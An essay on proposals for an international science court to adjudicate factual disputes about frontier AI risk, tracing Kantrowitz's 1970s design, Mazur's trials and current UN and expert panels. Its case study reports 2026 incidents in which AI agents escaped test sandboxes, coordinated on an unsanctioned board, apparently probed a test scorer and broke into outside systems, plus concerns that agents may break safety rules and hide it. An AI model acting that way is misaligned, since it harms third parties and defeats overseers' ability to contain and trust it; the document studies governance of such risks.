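# An international science court for advanced AI and existential risk: would it improve decisions?

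## What a science court is and what it would decide about advanced AI

A science court is a standing body that hears opposing expert advocates on a disputed scientific question and publishes a finding by judges who are not parties to the dispute. The American physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed one in 1967 as the "Institution for Scientific Judgment". A journalist later called it a "science court", a name Kantrowitz never liked. The White House took up the idea in the mid-1970s, but by 1980 the proposal had lost political support without ever being tested at full scale (Jurs 2010, *Science Court*).

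An international science court would do this work for many governments at once. It would consider existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects, especially those from frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The fear is that people will lose control of AI systems more capable than themselves, or that someone will use such systems to kill on a vast scale. Most of the questions a court could usefully hear are much narrower, such as whether a given model can break into a computer network without human help, and whether a given safety test would reveal that ability if the model had it.

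### Summarising, ruling and permitting

An expert panel summarises evidence, a science court rules on a disputed fact, and a regulator is a public body with legal power to permit, forbid or penalise an activity. Public debate tends to confuse the three. Mazur (1993), in *The Science Court*, gives an example from nuclear power that helps to distinguish the last two. Allan Mazur, a sociologist, had proposed much the same procedure as Kantrowitz and served with him on the White House task force that studied it. He writes that scientist-judges may be well placed to say whether x cases of cancer might occur in a population that receives y amount of radiation, but they have no special wisdom about whether their society should accept x cancers in return for electricity. A court could therefore rule on the cancer estimate, while the regulator, or the legislature behind it, would decide whether to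 accept that risk for the electricity.

A government could instead appoint a panel of experts to advise it. They would read the radiation studies, discuss them and report, usually by agreement and without opposing advocates. Many panels write consensus assessments, which state only what all the experts who wrote them can accept.

Bodies of this kind already exist for advanced AI. In 2023 the British government led twenty-eight countries and the European Union in launching the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, and by September 2025 the United Nations had announced a scientific panel similar to the one on climate change, according to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*. The rationale, according to a Carnegie Endowment paper (2024), is that countries with different interests and perceptions need a shared picture of reality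 before they can act together. The EU also regulates AI through its AI Act. Henna Virkkunen, the bloc's technology chief, told Reuters in October 2026 that the act was sufficient for the risks from rogue AI systems (bdnews24, 2026).

A panel can record that experts disagree about what a model can do, and a regulator can act on its own reading of that disagreement. Neither has to make the two sides answer each other in public before someone else decides who has the better evidence, and no other body clearly has that job.

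### Kantrowitz's case against the advisory committee

Kantrowitz was concerned with what he called mixed decisions, which combine new science with political or moral choices. These decisions often have to be made before scientists reach a consensus, so someone has to establish what the science supports at the time. That job usually went to a scientific advisory committee, a form of expert panel. Jurs reports that Kantrowitz rejected these committees because they often had members with preconceived ideas and often lacked public accountability. The science court thus began as an alternative to expert panels, which governments have since favoured for AI.

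Persuasion's *What Happens When the Scientists Disagree?* summarises his complaint that, outside committees, competing experts at the time made contradictory technical claims that nobody challenged in public. Mazur remembers newspaper advertisements that listed hundreds of scientists against nuclear power on one day and hundreds in favour on another. Readers could not learn from these lists where the two groups differed. Committees avoided such public disputes by holding the argument in private. In Undark's *Zeynep Pamuk on the Case for Creating Science Courts* (2022), the political theorist describes a norm, already in place by the 1970s and 1980s, that scientists argue behind closed doors and then present a united front.

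Kantrowitz proposed three rules. The court should separate the scientific part of a mixed decision from the political and moral part, judges should not also be advocates, and the court should publish its results so that others can reuse the reasoning and hold the judges to account. The second rule is the main safeguard against preconceived ideas. Judges have preconceptions too, but a committee member with a strong view both argues for it and helps write the verdict, whereas in a court that member would have to persuade someone else.

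Not everyone in the AI debate shares Kantrowitz's premise that decisions cannot wait for consensus. In October 2025 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists whose work on neural networks made current AI possible, signed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, AI that surpasses humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that developers can proceed safely and controllably, as BetaKit's *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call* reports. This makes a ban the default while scientists disagree; the opposite default is to let development continue. Kantrowitz's court would not choose between these defaults, but it would give a government something better to go on in the meantime than the fact that scientists disagree.

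### The dispute over the 2026 break-ins

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of AI agents (models that carry out many steps on a computer by themselves) when the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. Agents also compromised several government websites, according to *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*. On October 13, Hinton, Bengio and other scientists responded with an open letter that had 406 signatures, according to Arab 48's *علماء يقترحون رقابة دولية لتوثيق إخفاقات خروج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة* (2026). The signatories want developers to keep models capable of cyberattacks off outside networks for now, and they want an international body to set containment standards and record failures.

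Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. He regards the incidents as engineering failures and weak evidence about existential risk. El Destape's *Está delirando* and Perfil's column *Yann LeCun, un padrino que no tiene miedo* give his reasons. He thinks the agents did exactly what people had asked, and that the sandboxes, the isolated environments meant to hold them, leaked because of horrible design.

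Credentials will not settle this, since the three men won the same prize for the same body of work. All three are also involved in the dispute. Perfil's columnist points out that LeCun now runs AMI Labs, which is building a rival to the big laboratories' language models, and Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit that works on AI safety. These roles don't show that either man is wrong, but they are a good reason to want someone else to judge the dispute.

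The two camps agree that better safeguards could have prevented at least some of the incidents. The letter describes some of them as "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices". Toby Walsh, an Australian computer scientist who signed it, said that basic measures such as isolating the test environment and giving the systems fewer permissions could have prevented some of the breaches. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, thinks AI is "completely in our control" and also says that better containment and monitoring could have prevented the incidents, according to Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang says AI cyber incidents should not be tolerated*.

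Mazur would have expected this overlap. In a small trial at Syracuse University, he refereed between scientists who disagreed about the health hazards of high-voltage power lines. They had testified at the same regulatory hearings for years but had never communicated directly about their differences. He asked the side that warned of a hazard for a list of factual claims and sent it to the other side, who called the claims vague and untestable. The first side revised the list, and their opponents found the new version much better. Mazur stopped there, before any judge had ruled. Across this and a few similar trials, he found that the adversaries disagreed about fewer facts than anyone had thought, and that the most useful product was two lists, one of the facts both sides accept and a shorter one of those they still dispute. Mazur was a proponent of the procedure, so his report of its success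 calls for some caution, though the exchange of lists is simple enough for others to repeat.

For the break-ins, the list of accepted facts would include the poor isolation of the test environments and the likelihood that better isolation would have stopped at least some of the breaches. The list of disputed facts would include whether the agents did as they were told, as LeCun says. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the July attack. In August 2026 it reported, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. The use of that board counts against LeCun's account. METR's reading of the motive partly supports him, since the agents seemed mainly to be trying to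 understand how the test's scorer worked, which is at least close to their assigned task. An advocate on each side would have to say which instructions the agents followed and which they broke.

A second disputed fact is how well people can predict what such models will do with an outside connection. The signatories think this ability is limited, so they want better containment as well as better-behaved models. If LeCun is right that the failures were ordinary engineering problems, competent engineering should keep working as models improve. Evidence can bear on that claim about future systems.

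Even if a science court agreed with LeCun on every fact about the incidents, governments would still be free to regulate in response. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, gave a diagnosis close to LeCun's when he blamed OpenAI's management, not a group of agents, for the Hugging Face attack. But Perfil's columnist notes that LeCun concludes there is nothing to be scared of, while Bessent concludes that the companies must answer for what happened.

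In Mazur's trials, the few claims still in dispute at the end were always ones that nobody could resolve, usually because suitable data did not exist. He concluded that a science court might not need judges at all. Some AI questions will also be impossible to resolve, especially those about systems that nobody has built. Others differ from the power-line case because the data exist in the logs and test results of the companies that made the models.

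### Who decides now

Those companies also do most of the judging. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity, under a framework that OpenAI wrote for itself. Anthropic issued its own risk rating for Claude Opus 5.5 that month. In Kantrowitz's terms, the advocate and the judge are the same firm. Outside evaluators do some testing, but companies and governments can restrict the terms. Tamindir's *Yapay Zekânın Öncülerinden Uyarı* (2026) relays a Reuters report that OpenAI and Anthropic want to limit what evaluators may do with what they learn. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reports that Washington had only just lifted a block on early access for Britain's AI Security Institute. The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September is voluntary and has no formal enforcement mechanism.

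Developers' assessments of their own models have some value, and a court would have to improve on them. Developers have full access to their models and can test them before anyone else knows they exist. They sometimes reach findings that go against their commercial interests. A Critical rating was unlikely to appeal to cautious customers, and OpenAI restricted Astra's strongest cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. But outsiders cannot easily tell whether a developer's verdict is candid or just convenient, and when a developer finds its own model safe, no opposing expert has a right to reply.

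### What would count as an improvement

A court could improve on this baseline in accuracy, calibration, timeliness, how much decision-makers use its findings, and how much harm its mistakes do. Most of these criteria date from the 1970s. Jurs lists accuracy among the goals of the court's proponents, and the White House task force wanted credible technical bases for urgent policy decisions, which implies that findings should be timely and that decision-makers should use them.

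Accuracy is the share of findings that later evidence supports. Used alone, it rewards timidity, because a court can avoid making false statements about the world by declaring every question unanswerable. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated court gives a probability of 70% to each of a hundred claims, about seventy should prove true. But if half of all claims are true, a court that always says 50% is perfectly calibrated without showing which claims are more likely to be true. Forecasters address this problem with the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the claim proves true and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. The court that always says 50% scores 0.25, while a court that says 90% about claims of which nine in ten prove true scores 0.09.

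Acting in time may be the hardest part of a science court's work on AI. Reuters reported on August 7, in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*, that OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level of cybersecurity risk. The rollout had begun by September 3, according to AFP's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra*. A court that learned of the problem from the August announcement would have had 27 days to choose judges, hear both sides and publish its findings. It could take longer over questions that remain relevant after a single model, such as whether a type of sandbox can contain the models run inside it.

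Decision-makers may ignore a science court's findings even when they are correct. In all of Mazur's trials, the side that was losing the policy fight wanted the hearing, and the side that was winning had to be prodded into it. If AI followed that pattern, companies content with voluntary rules would be reluctant to participate, and officials who side with them would have reasons to ignore the result.

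A science court can err by finding danger where there is none (a false alarm) or by finding safety where there is danger (a missed danger). Suppose two courts each hear a hundred questions and get ninety right, but one makes ten false alarms and the other misses ten dangers. They would be equally accurate, but their errors would have different consequences. False alarms delay useful systems, and LeCun worries that large firms could also shape the resulting rules to protect themselves against newcomers. A missed danger could lead to damaged infrastructure or, at worst, a catastrophe that leaves nobody alive to correct the finding.

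That last possibility also limits what anyone can learn from a court's record. Nobody can score a finding about extinction by waiting to see whether it was right. The scores would have to come from questions that can be settled sooner, such as whether a particular model escapes a particular sandbox, and a court could do well on those for years and still be poor at judging the larger risk.

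## How the proposed courts and panels would work

Nobody appears to have published a detailed plan for an international science court for AI under that name. Anyone who wants such a plan has to combine parts that were designed separately. An American task force designed the hearing procedure in 1976. Judge Richard Posner later proposed a board that could forbid dangerous projects, and since 2023 researchers have designed several international bodies for AI. The United Nations has set up an international AI panel of forty experts, which published its first report in July 2026.

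### The hearing designed in 1976

In early 1976 the Ford administration set up the task force, chaired by Kantrowitz, to work out how a science court would run. According to Jurs, its members adopted most of the scheme Kantrowitz had published the year before and added the practical details. They wanted to test the procedure on a series of real cases before it became permanent.

To start a case, a small administrative office would look for a government agency that had to make a decision while scientists disagreed about the facts. The office would need the agency's help to obtain non-public information. It would also need enough money to pay for both sides' cases, so that neither could win by outspending the other.

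The task force required a dispute to have two sides, such as whether the government should ban fluorocarbons because of their effect on the ozone layer. It offered no procedure for a dispute with three or four positions, which limits its usefulness for AI. Scientists who worry about losing control of AI disagree about how and how soon it would happen, so a court would have to split their dispute with the sceptics into several two-sided questions.

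Each side would then need an advocate, whom the task force called a case manager. The court would invite interested groups to submit proposals for arguing a side and choose among them, much as a government chooses a contractor. Another option was to poll the groups and let them pick their own advocate. The first method gives the court more control over quality, while the second makes it harder for a losing side to say that the wrong person spoke for it.

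Scientific societies would suggest judges, and the office would screen them for competence and bias. The three judges chosen would come from fields close to the disputed one but not from that field, because Kantrowitz thought specialists would already have made up their minds. A referee, with a lawyer's help, would enforce the rules. Both case managers would have to accept the judges, the referee and the procedure before the hearing could start. That would make later complaints about an unfair court less convincing, but it would also let a reluctant side delay the case indefinitely.

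The exchange of factual statements came next. Martin (1979), in *Can Government Deal with Science?*, uses the example of saccharin, the artificial sweetener. The court would have to say whether it causes cancer in human beings and, if so, to what degree and under what circumstances. Suppose the case manager who thinks saccharin dangerous submits three statements:

1. Rats fed large doses develop more tumours than rats fed none.
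2. People who consume ordinary amounts also run a higher risk.
3. The risk is too high for saccharin to stay on sale.

The judges would strike out the third statement because it expresses a value. The opposing case manager would accept or challenge each of the others, and might well accept the one about rats and challenge the one about people. The court would publish the accepted statement straight away. Mazur considers this list of accepted facts the task force's most important addition to the earlier proposals.

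A mediator would then try to reword the challenged statement until both sides could accept it. For instance, the opponent might agree that ordinary consumption could raise the risk by no more than a certain amount. If mediation failed, each case manager would write a paper setting out the evidence and then publicly answer questions from the other case manager and the judges. Any relevant evidence would be admissible.

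Martin, a law professor at the University of Michigan, most wanted to borrow this cross-examination from the courts. He complained of reading two learned discussions of an issue that reached opposite results and never seemed to answer each other's arguments. The questions could be oral or written, and a referee could stop anyone from badgering a witness. Martin thought it essential that each side address the other in the same terms and explain why they differed.

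After another attempt at mediation, the judges would write an opinion on whatever was still in dispute. According to Jurs, the published result would contain the uncontested statements, the contested statements with the court's findings, and the areas where the judges had too little evidence to make a finding. Many findings would include a probability or a margin of error. The judges would also name the research most likely to reduce the uncertainty.

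Kantrowitz (1977) explains in *Science Court Experiment* that the court would make no decisions or recommendations about public action, so any ban on saccharin would be up to the agency. Supporters hoped officials would give the court's findings "presumptive validity", which means treating them as correct until someone produced good evidence against them.

### Why the plan lapsed

In September 1976 more than 250 people met in Leesburg, Virginia, to discuss the plan. The anthropologist Margaret Mead, its most famous critic, had endorsed a trial run by the end of the meeting. Some critics still thought scientists could not separate facts from values, and others feared that a court would stifle dissent by giving one view official standing. Accounts of the meeting disagree about how much support the plan had, but by January 1977 the leaders of twenty-eight scientific organisations had endorsed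 an experiment. Both presidential candidates had accepted the general idea, and a grant from the National Science Foundation seemed close.

Jimmy Carter replaced Gerald Ford as president that same month. Mazur remembers that the new White House had other priorities but was not hostile to the court. Jurs finds that the commitment faded without any announcement. The one serious attempt to use the procedure in a real dispute, over a power line in Minnesota, ended without a hearing because the parties never agreed to hold one.

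Kantrowitz had a harsher explanation. He thought politicians and scientists in Washington paid lip service to the need for new procedures but would not help to create an institution "that might not be easy to control". Disappointment over his own proposal may have shaped this view, but Martin, who had less at stake, made a similar argument in 1979. He argued that decision-makers are suspicious of radical change and more likely to cooperate with someone who helps them improve what they have than with someone who proposes new institutions that would diminish their authority.

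Martin therefore suggested keeping the procedure but dropping the court. One group of experts would write general guidelines for finding facts, including cross-examination, impartial referees and clear labels for uncertainty. A more permanent group would then help each agency adapt them. This would also be cheaper than a science court, for which estimates of the first year's cost ran from one to ten million dollars. Martin doubted that anything so grand would suit more than a few problems of great national importance. He understood that Kantrowitz had begun to emphasize procedures more than institutions.

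Kantrowitz also claimed that the threat of a science court could be enough to settle a dispute. He said the prospect of a hearing had brought together the parties in a disagreement over routine X-ray screening for breast cancer in women under fifty, and that professional societies had changed their official recommendation. He also said the federal energy agency had successfully used the procedure to compare designs for fusion reactors. Both accounts are his own, and it is hard to tell whether the societies would have changed their recommendation anyway.

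By 1993 Mazur thought the opportunity for a science court had passed. The protest groups of the 1970s had grown into professional lobbies that worked with Congress and the agencies, so technical controversies looked less chaotic. He didn't think they were any better resolved, but because they seemed more orderly, fewer people saw a need for a new institution. The disputes about AI in 2026 are much less orderly, which may help a new proposal. An international court would also depend less on a single election. But every government that joined would be paying for something it could not control, and those with the largest AI industries would have the most to lose from an unwelcome finding.

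### Posner's board

In *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), Posner, then a federal appeals judge, proposed measures against scientific dangers, including a federal board that could forbid projects that unduly endanger human survival.

One of his examples was a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory. Some people feared that its collisions might produce an exotic form of matter that would convert the rest of the Earth into more of itself. The laboratory's director asked a group of physicists to assess the danger, and they found no credible risk. They had the right expertise, but their profession wanted the collider's results, and the laboratory had chosen them. A federal board would have taken the final decision away from the laboratory.

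Posner's board would be a regulator because applying the word "unduly" requires both an estimate of the risk and a judgment about how much risk the research is worth. Kantrowitz wanted different people to do these two jobs. The proposals could be combined, with a science court estimating the chance of disaster and a board deciding whether to accept it. If the board did both, outsiders would find it hard to tell whether a ban rested on evidence of danger or on a low opinion of the project.

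A board with this power would also learn little from its false alarms, since a project it had forbidden could never prove safe. And it would have no power over projects abroad. A US federal board could have closed a collider on Long Island but not the larger one that opened near Geneva in 2008. AI poses the same problem, because developers in several countries are building models at once.

### The bodies proposed for AI

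*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), by Lewis Ho and colleagues, proposed a Commission on Frontier AI. Governments would set it up, and its experts would try to reach a consensus on the opportunities and risks of the most advanced systems. A separate organisation would set international standards and might also check whether countries complied. Like Kantrowitz, Ho and colleagues kept scientific assessment separate from rule-making, but their commission would seek agreement among experts instead of hearing them argue against each other.

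Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, doubted that any one organisation could do even the assessment. Their plan came out of a workshop that the Carnegie Endowment and the Oxford Martin School held in July 2024. They thought several aims of an assessment conflicted. Governments are more likely to accept a report they helped write, but their involvement slows the work and can dilute the findings. Peer-reviewed research is more reliable, but much of the latest evidence about frontier AI is in companies' private files. A report that covers only the gravest risks can be finished quickly, but many countries care at least as much about access to the technology.

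They recommended two reports. The United Nations would produce the first over several years, covering a broad range of AI issues and closely involving member states. The process would resemble that of the climate panel IPCC, whose summaries governments approve line by line. Independent scientists would write the second report every year, covering only the risks of advanced AI. It would succeed the report Britain launched in 2023, with more countries involved and a permanent host. The candidates for host were the network of national AI safety institutes, the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries) and the International Science Council. But the network's future was uncertain, the OECD was exclusive, and the Council had weaker funding.

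Neither report would settle a dispute as a court would, though the British one allowed some dissent. Representatives of thirty countries could comment on the drafts and record their disagreement, and the Irish representative recorded an objection that the tone was excessively negative. But the chair had full editorial control, so no one had to answer these objections.

Other designs go much further and would let a treaty body halt development. In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed the Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work.) MAGIC would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI, and its member states would enforce a moratorium on everyone else. Its three designers said they had not addressed whether such a moratorium was politically feasible.

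A science court would still have disputes to settle under such a treaty, because the members would agree that private development was too dangerous but still argue about where the ban begins. MAGIC would allow narrow AI, meaning systems built for limited tasks, so a company whose model had been stopped would have every reason to say that it was narrow. Whether the model is narrow is partly a factual question about what it can do, and the consortium would be a poor choice to answer it because it would be the only lawful developer of advanced AI.

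The open letter of October 2026 asks for less than a moratorium on development. The first task of the body its signatories want is to set containment standards, which is a regulator's job or close to it. Recording failures is closer to an accident investigator's work and could be valuable to a court. In the dispute over the 2026 break-ins, the two sides have had to argue from what OpenAI disclosed and what a few outside investigators could see. A standing record that used the same categories for every incident would give opposing experts a common set of facts to start from.

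### The United Nations panel

Among recent international proposals, the United Nations' scientific panel is the closest to a working institution. The General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. In February 2026 it appointed forty members from more than 2,600 candidates, after the United States requested a recorded vote. Business Standard's *New AI panel to give insights on opportunities, risks and impacts* (2026) reports that members serve for three years in a personal capacity, so they do not speak for their governments or employers. The first co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

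The Panel is advisory. It produces an annual report and shorter thematic briefs, which must be relevant to policy but not prescribe it. These inform the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments. Guterres told the Panel's first meeting on March 3 that its mandate was "intentionally broad" (*Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*), since it runs from frontier systems to effects that societies already feel. The mandate excludes military AI, which would be a large gap for a body concerned with existential risk, because some of the capabilities that worry scientists most, such as breaking into computer networks, are also useful to armies.

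The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* came out on July 1, 2026, about four months after that first meeting. It covers seven areas, from the science of AI and its economic effects to human rights and child safety. The members' central warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. They also warn that governments need evidence in order to act, but that it may be too late by the time the evidence is clear. dpa-AFX's *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks* lists more specific findings, including that nobody has reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems.

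A week later, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden questioned how the Panel had reached its findings. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, point out that the Panel's mandate is to document both consensus and disagreement among scientists. They found that its report presents a smooth general consensus, with only a note that "no member endorses every point". The Panel had not explained how it settles the text when its forty members disagree. Readers also cannot tell which findings were contested, by how many members or for what reasons, information that the 1976 procedure would have included in the verdict.

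Tucker and colleagues' other complaints concern money and evidence. The Panel names its funders, which are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, but gives no amounts or conditions, and it had published no declarations of its members' interests. Tucker and colleagues stress that this is not evidence of capture, the control of a body by an interest it is meant to judge. They also note that the members criticise developers for assessing their own systems but rely heavily on developers' evidence for claims about what AI can do. That criticism is fair, but the Panel has few alternatives because its members have no power to make a company hand over test results.

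Tucker and colleagues also asked whether governments could filter the findings. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has since answered part of this question. Its press release of September 21, 2026, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026 Incident*, states that its findings are not subject to review or approval by the United Nations and that the secretariat does not direct its scientific work. This gives the members more freedom than scientists have when they write IPCC summaries. It also departs from the advice of Pouget and colleagues, who wanted the UN to concentrate on involving governments. They had warned that a purely scientist-led process at the UN could dilute the material on risk and still lack the legitimacy that governments' participation brings. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony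 Oweke, who once negotiated on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes a fragile balance between governments' need for assessments that take account of political realities and scientists' need for freedom from political influence.

The September press release announced the Panel's first thematic brief, on the break-in at Hugging Face. The brief appeared about ten weeks after the attack, which is quick for an international body but much longer than the 27 days between OpenAI's warning about Astra and the model's rollout. The Panel's members define loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. They find that three conditions for it were present in the attack: a misaligned goal (one the developers did not intend), the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. They do not predict a severe loss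 of control, but they refuse to treat the uncertainty about it as evidence that the systems will stay controllable.

The brief covers much the same dispute as the one between Bengio and Yann LeCun. The Panel's members agree with LeCun that people overlooked basic cybersecurity, which they say is the immediate lesson. They disagree with him about whether the agents did as they were told. They are more concerned that today's training methods may give agents goals that nobody chose, and that such agents may break safety rules on purpose and hide it.

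In a science court, LeCun's side would have received the claim about goals as a precise statement, challenged it, and questioned whoever defended it. The Panel's procedure does not give LeCun that opportunity. Its co-chair, Bengio, is also one of the best-known advocates on the other side, and he signed the scientists' letter three weeks after the brief appeared. The brief may well be right, and Bengio is one of forty members. But Kantrowitz's second rule, that judges should not also be advocates, exists for cases like this one, where readers who distrust the advocate have an excuse to dismiss the finding.

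The next annual report is due in time for the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

### The bodies side by side

| Body | Who may bring a question | Who judges | Are opponents heard? | What the verdict does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US task force's science court (1976) | The court's office, by arrangement with a government agency | Three scientists from neighbouring fields | Yes, with cross-examination in public | States facts and probabilities for the agency to use |
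| Posner's board (2004) | The US government, when a project may threaten human survival | A federal board | No set procedure | Can forbid the project |
| Commission on Frontier AI (2023) | The governments that set it up | Experts seeking consensus | No opposing advocates | Informs governments |
| MAGIC (2023) | Nobody; the treaty bans outside development in advance | The member states | No | Stops all advanced AI development outside the consortium |
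| Carnegie and Oxford plan, UN report (2024) | Member states, which agree the scope | Scientists and governments together | Governments negotiate the text; no opposing advocates | Informs governments and helps to commit them |
| Carnegie and Oxford plan, yearly report (2024) | Nobody; the topic is always the risks of advanced AI | Independent scientists | No opposing advocates | Informs governments and the UN report |
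| Body sought in the scientists' letter (2026) | Nobody; it would respond to containment failures | An international body | No hearing proposed | Sets containment standards and records failures |
| UN Panel (in operation since 2026) | The General Assembly set the scope; how the Panel chooses topics within it is unclear | Forty experts in a personal capacity | No opposing advocates | Informs the Global Dialogue without prescribing policy |

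Only the oldest design in the table gives opponents a right to be heard, and nobody has tried it at full scale. The task force designed it for a single country, as Posner designed his board. Adding its hearing to an existing body would be easier than founding a court. The UN Panel, for example, could keep its annual report as it is and hold a hearing for a thematic brief when experts openly disagree about the facts. Its members could choose three colleagues on the panel who had taken no public side to act as judges, invite an advocate from each camp, and publish the accepted and disputed statements along with the judges' findings. This would follow Martin's advice to improve the institutions that decision-makers already have.

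Evidence would be harder to get. The 1976 task force could count on a domestic agency to help with non-public information. For frontier AI, a few companies, most of them American, hold the equivalent information. The British-led report had no way to take in proprietary or classified data, and the UN Panel cannot demand it. Without some right of access, both advocates would have to argue from what the developers chose to release, and the judges could often only report that the evidence was missing.

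## Turning a dispute about AI into a question science can answer

Judges could not rule on whether a model is "safe", even with full access to a company's test results, because the word covers both what the model can do and how much risk people should accept. The 1976 plan left values to politics, so the docket question (the exact question the court agrees to hear) would have to be about facts alone.

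On the letters page of Physics Today in August 1976, Hurwitz, writing from Wesleyan University, warned that even indisputable facts go only part of the way towards a wise course. Kantrowitz agreed that the court must avoid recommending policy, and added that if it failed to do so "its influence will be destroyed". A court that recommended a ban would give the ban's opponents a reason to doubt its facts.

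Supporters did not claim that facts and values could be completely separated. *Separating Disputes over Facts from Disputes over Values* (Mazur, Marino and Becker, 1981) proposed removing only blatant value judgments from factual statements. Values could stay if all the opposing groups shared them or if they were too subtle to affect a practical decision. For example, the word "attack" carries disapproval, but replacing it with a blander word would not change a finding about how many AI agents took part.

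### Values inside the facts

Barry Casper, a physicist at Carleton College, objected that somebody has to choose the questions. According to Jurs, Casper argued that this choice usually depends on political and value judgments. He also thought that separating the facts from other considerations was undesirable even where possible, because those considerations are what make an issue important.

The philosopher Richard Rudner had made a deeper objection in 1953, in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong the evidence should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People rightly want better evidence that a drug contains no lethal ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is sound.

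Mazur and his co-authors meant the following example as a warning about wording, but it also supports Rudner's case. By convention, scientists call a difference significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. Suppose a court has to say whether people exposed to radiation get significantly more colon cancers, and the figure is 6%. The court must answer no, even though the result suggests that the radiation did cause cancers. That answer depends on the 5% threshold, and whoever chose it had already decided how to weigh false alarms against missed dangers.

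The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject anything. They can state a probability and let someone else decide what to do about it. The 1976 task force had much the same idea. Stating a probability removes the most obvious value judgment, but not all of them. Heather Douglas, another philosopher, pointed out in 2000 that scientists also make value judgments when they collect and classify data. In her best-known case, pathologists examining rat livers from studies of dioxin, a toxic pollutant, had to decide whether ambiguous growths were cancerous. Counting the doubtful growths risked a false alarm, while leaving them out risked missing a danger. A judge who sees only the final count cannot undo that choice.

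Rudner and Douglas show that a science court could not be free of values. It could still publish the choices behind a result and show how the result changes under different choices. For example, if dioxin looks dangerous however the pathologists read the doubtful slides, the dispute over the slides does not matter to the decision.

Even a court that did this well could not answer some questions. In 1972 the physicist Alvin Weinberg gave the name "trans-science" to questions that people can ask of science but that science cannot answer. Jurs uses the term for the moral and political parts of an issue, but Weinberg also included questions of plain fact. An experiment to detect the genetic effects of a very small dose of radiation could require billions of mice. Directly measuring the chance of a very rare reactor accident would mean running a great many reactors for thousands of years. How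 likely people are to lose control of a future AI system is a question of this kind, since the system does not exist and nobody could repeat the experiment.

Weinberg suggested adversarial hearings for trans-scientific questions, and Kantrowitz later adopted them for factual questions. Cross-examination can show how much of an expert's estimate rests on evidence and how much on judgment, but it cannot supply missing experimental data.

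### The power line in Minnesota

The nearest thing to a real test of the science court failed because the parties could not agree on what the court should consider. In 1973 two electricity cooperatives announced a 172-mile high-voltage line across western Minnesota. According to a news item beneath *US and Japan discuss joint fusion projects* in the November 1978 Physics Today, federal agencies would not let the line follow the interstate highways because it would be "unsightly", and state agencies ruled out wildlife areas. The utilities then proposed routes that ran diagonally across farmers' fields. In an interview published by the Chicago radio station WFMT, Paul Wellstone, a political scientist who studied the protest against the line, told Studs Terkel how it began. In June 1974 a young farmer named Jim Nelson found out by accident that the line would cross his land.

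Rudy Perpich became governor in December 1976. His staff sorted the complaints into three groups: how much the farmers were being paid, whether the utilities had followed the law in choosing the route, and whether the line endangered health and safety. They thought the existing courts and the legislature could handle payment and procedure. For health and safety, Perpich proposed a science court in March 1977, and the Ford Foundation and the National Science Foundation were willing to fund it.

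The utilities also wanted to limit the court to health and safety. The farmers wanted it to consider the need for the line, alternative routes, the effects on farming, and the use of eminent domain, the legal power to take private land for public purposes. They also wanted the governor, not scientists, to be the judge. Perpich rejected both demands in the spring of 1978, and the court never sat. Oxford Political Review's *Zeynep Pamuk on Politics and Expertise* (2024) is therefore wrong to say that Minnesota "implemented" one. It also says the farmers saw the court as a ploy to give power to unelected experts, which would explain why they preferred a governor.

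Ronnie Brooks, the governor's assistant, maintained that health and safety were by far the main issues the farmers had raised. Casper and Wellstone interviewed protesting farmers and came to a different view, which Physics Today summarises. They thought the protesters talked about health partly because procedures such as environmental impact statements steered them towards it, and partly because uncertain threats to health were useful for organising a protest. The farmers' basic complaint was that they had to give up land without their consent, for a social need they doubted was real. A science court would have considered "only quite peripheral technical issues". If it had found the line harmless, the farmers would have lost a good argument, but their complaint about losing land without consent would have remained.

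Casper was hardly neutral by then. He had run for lieutenant governor on a campaign based on the power line, and his ticket won 20% of the primary vote against Perpich's. But the farmers' demands support his reading, since most of the topics they wanted to add were unrelated to health.

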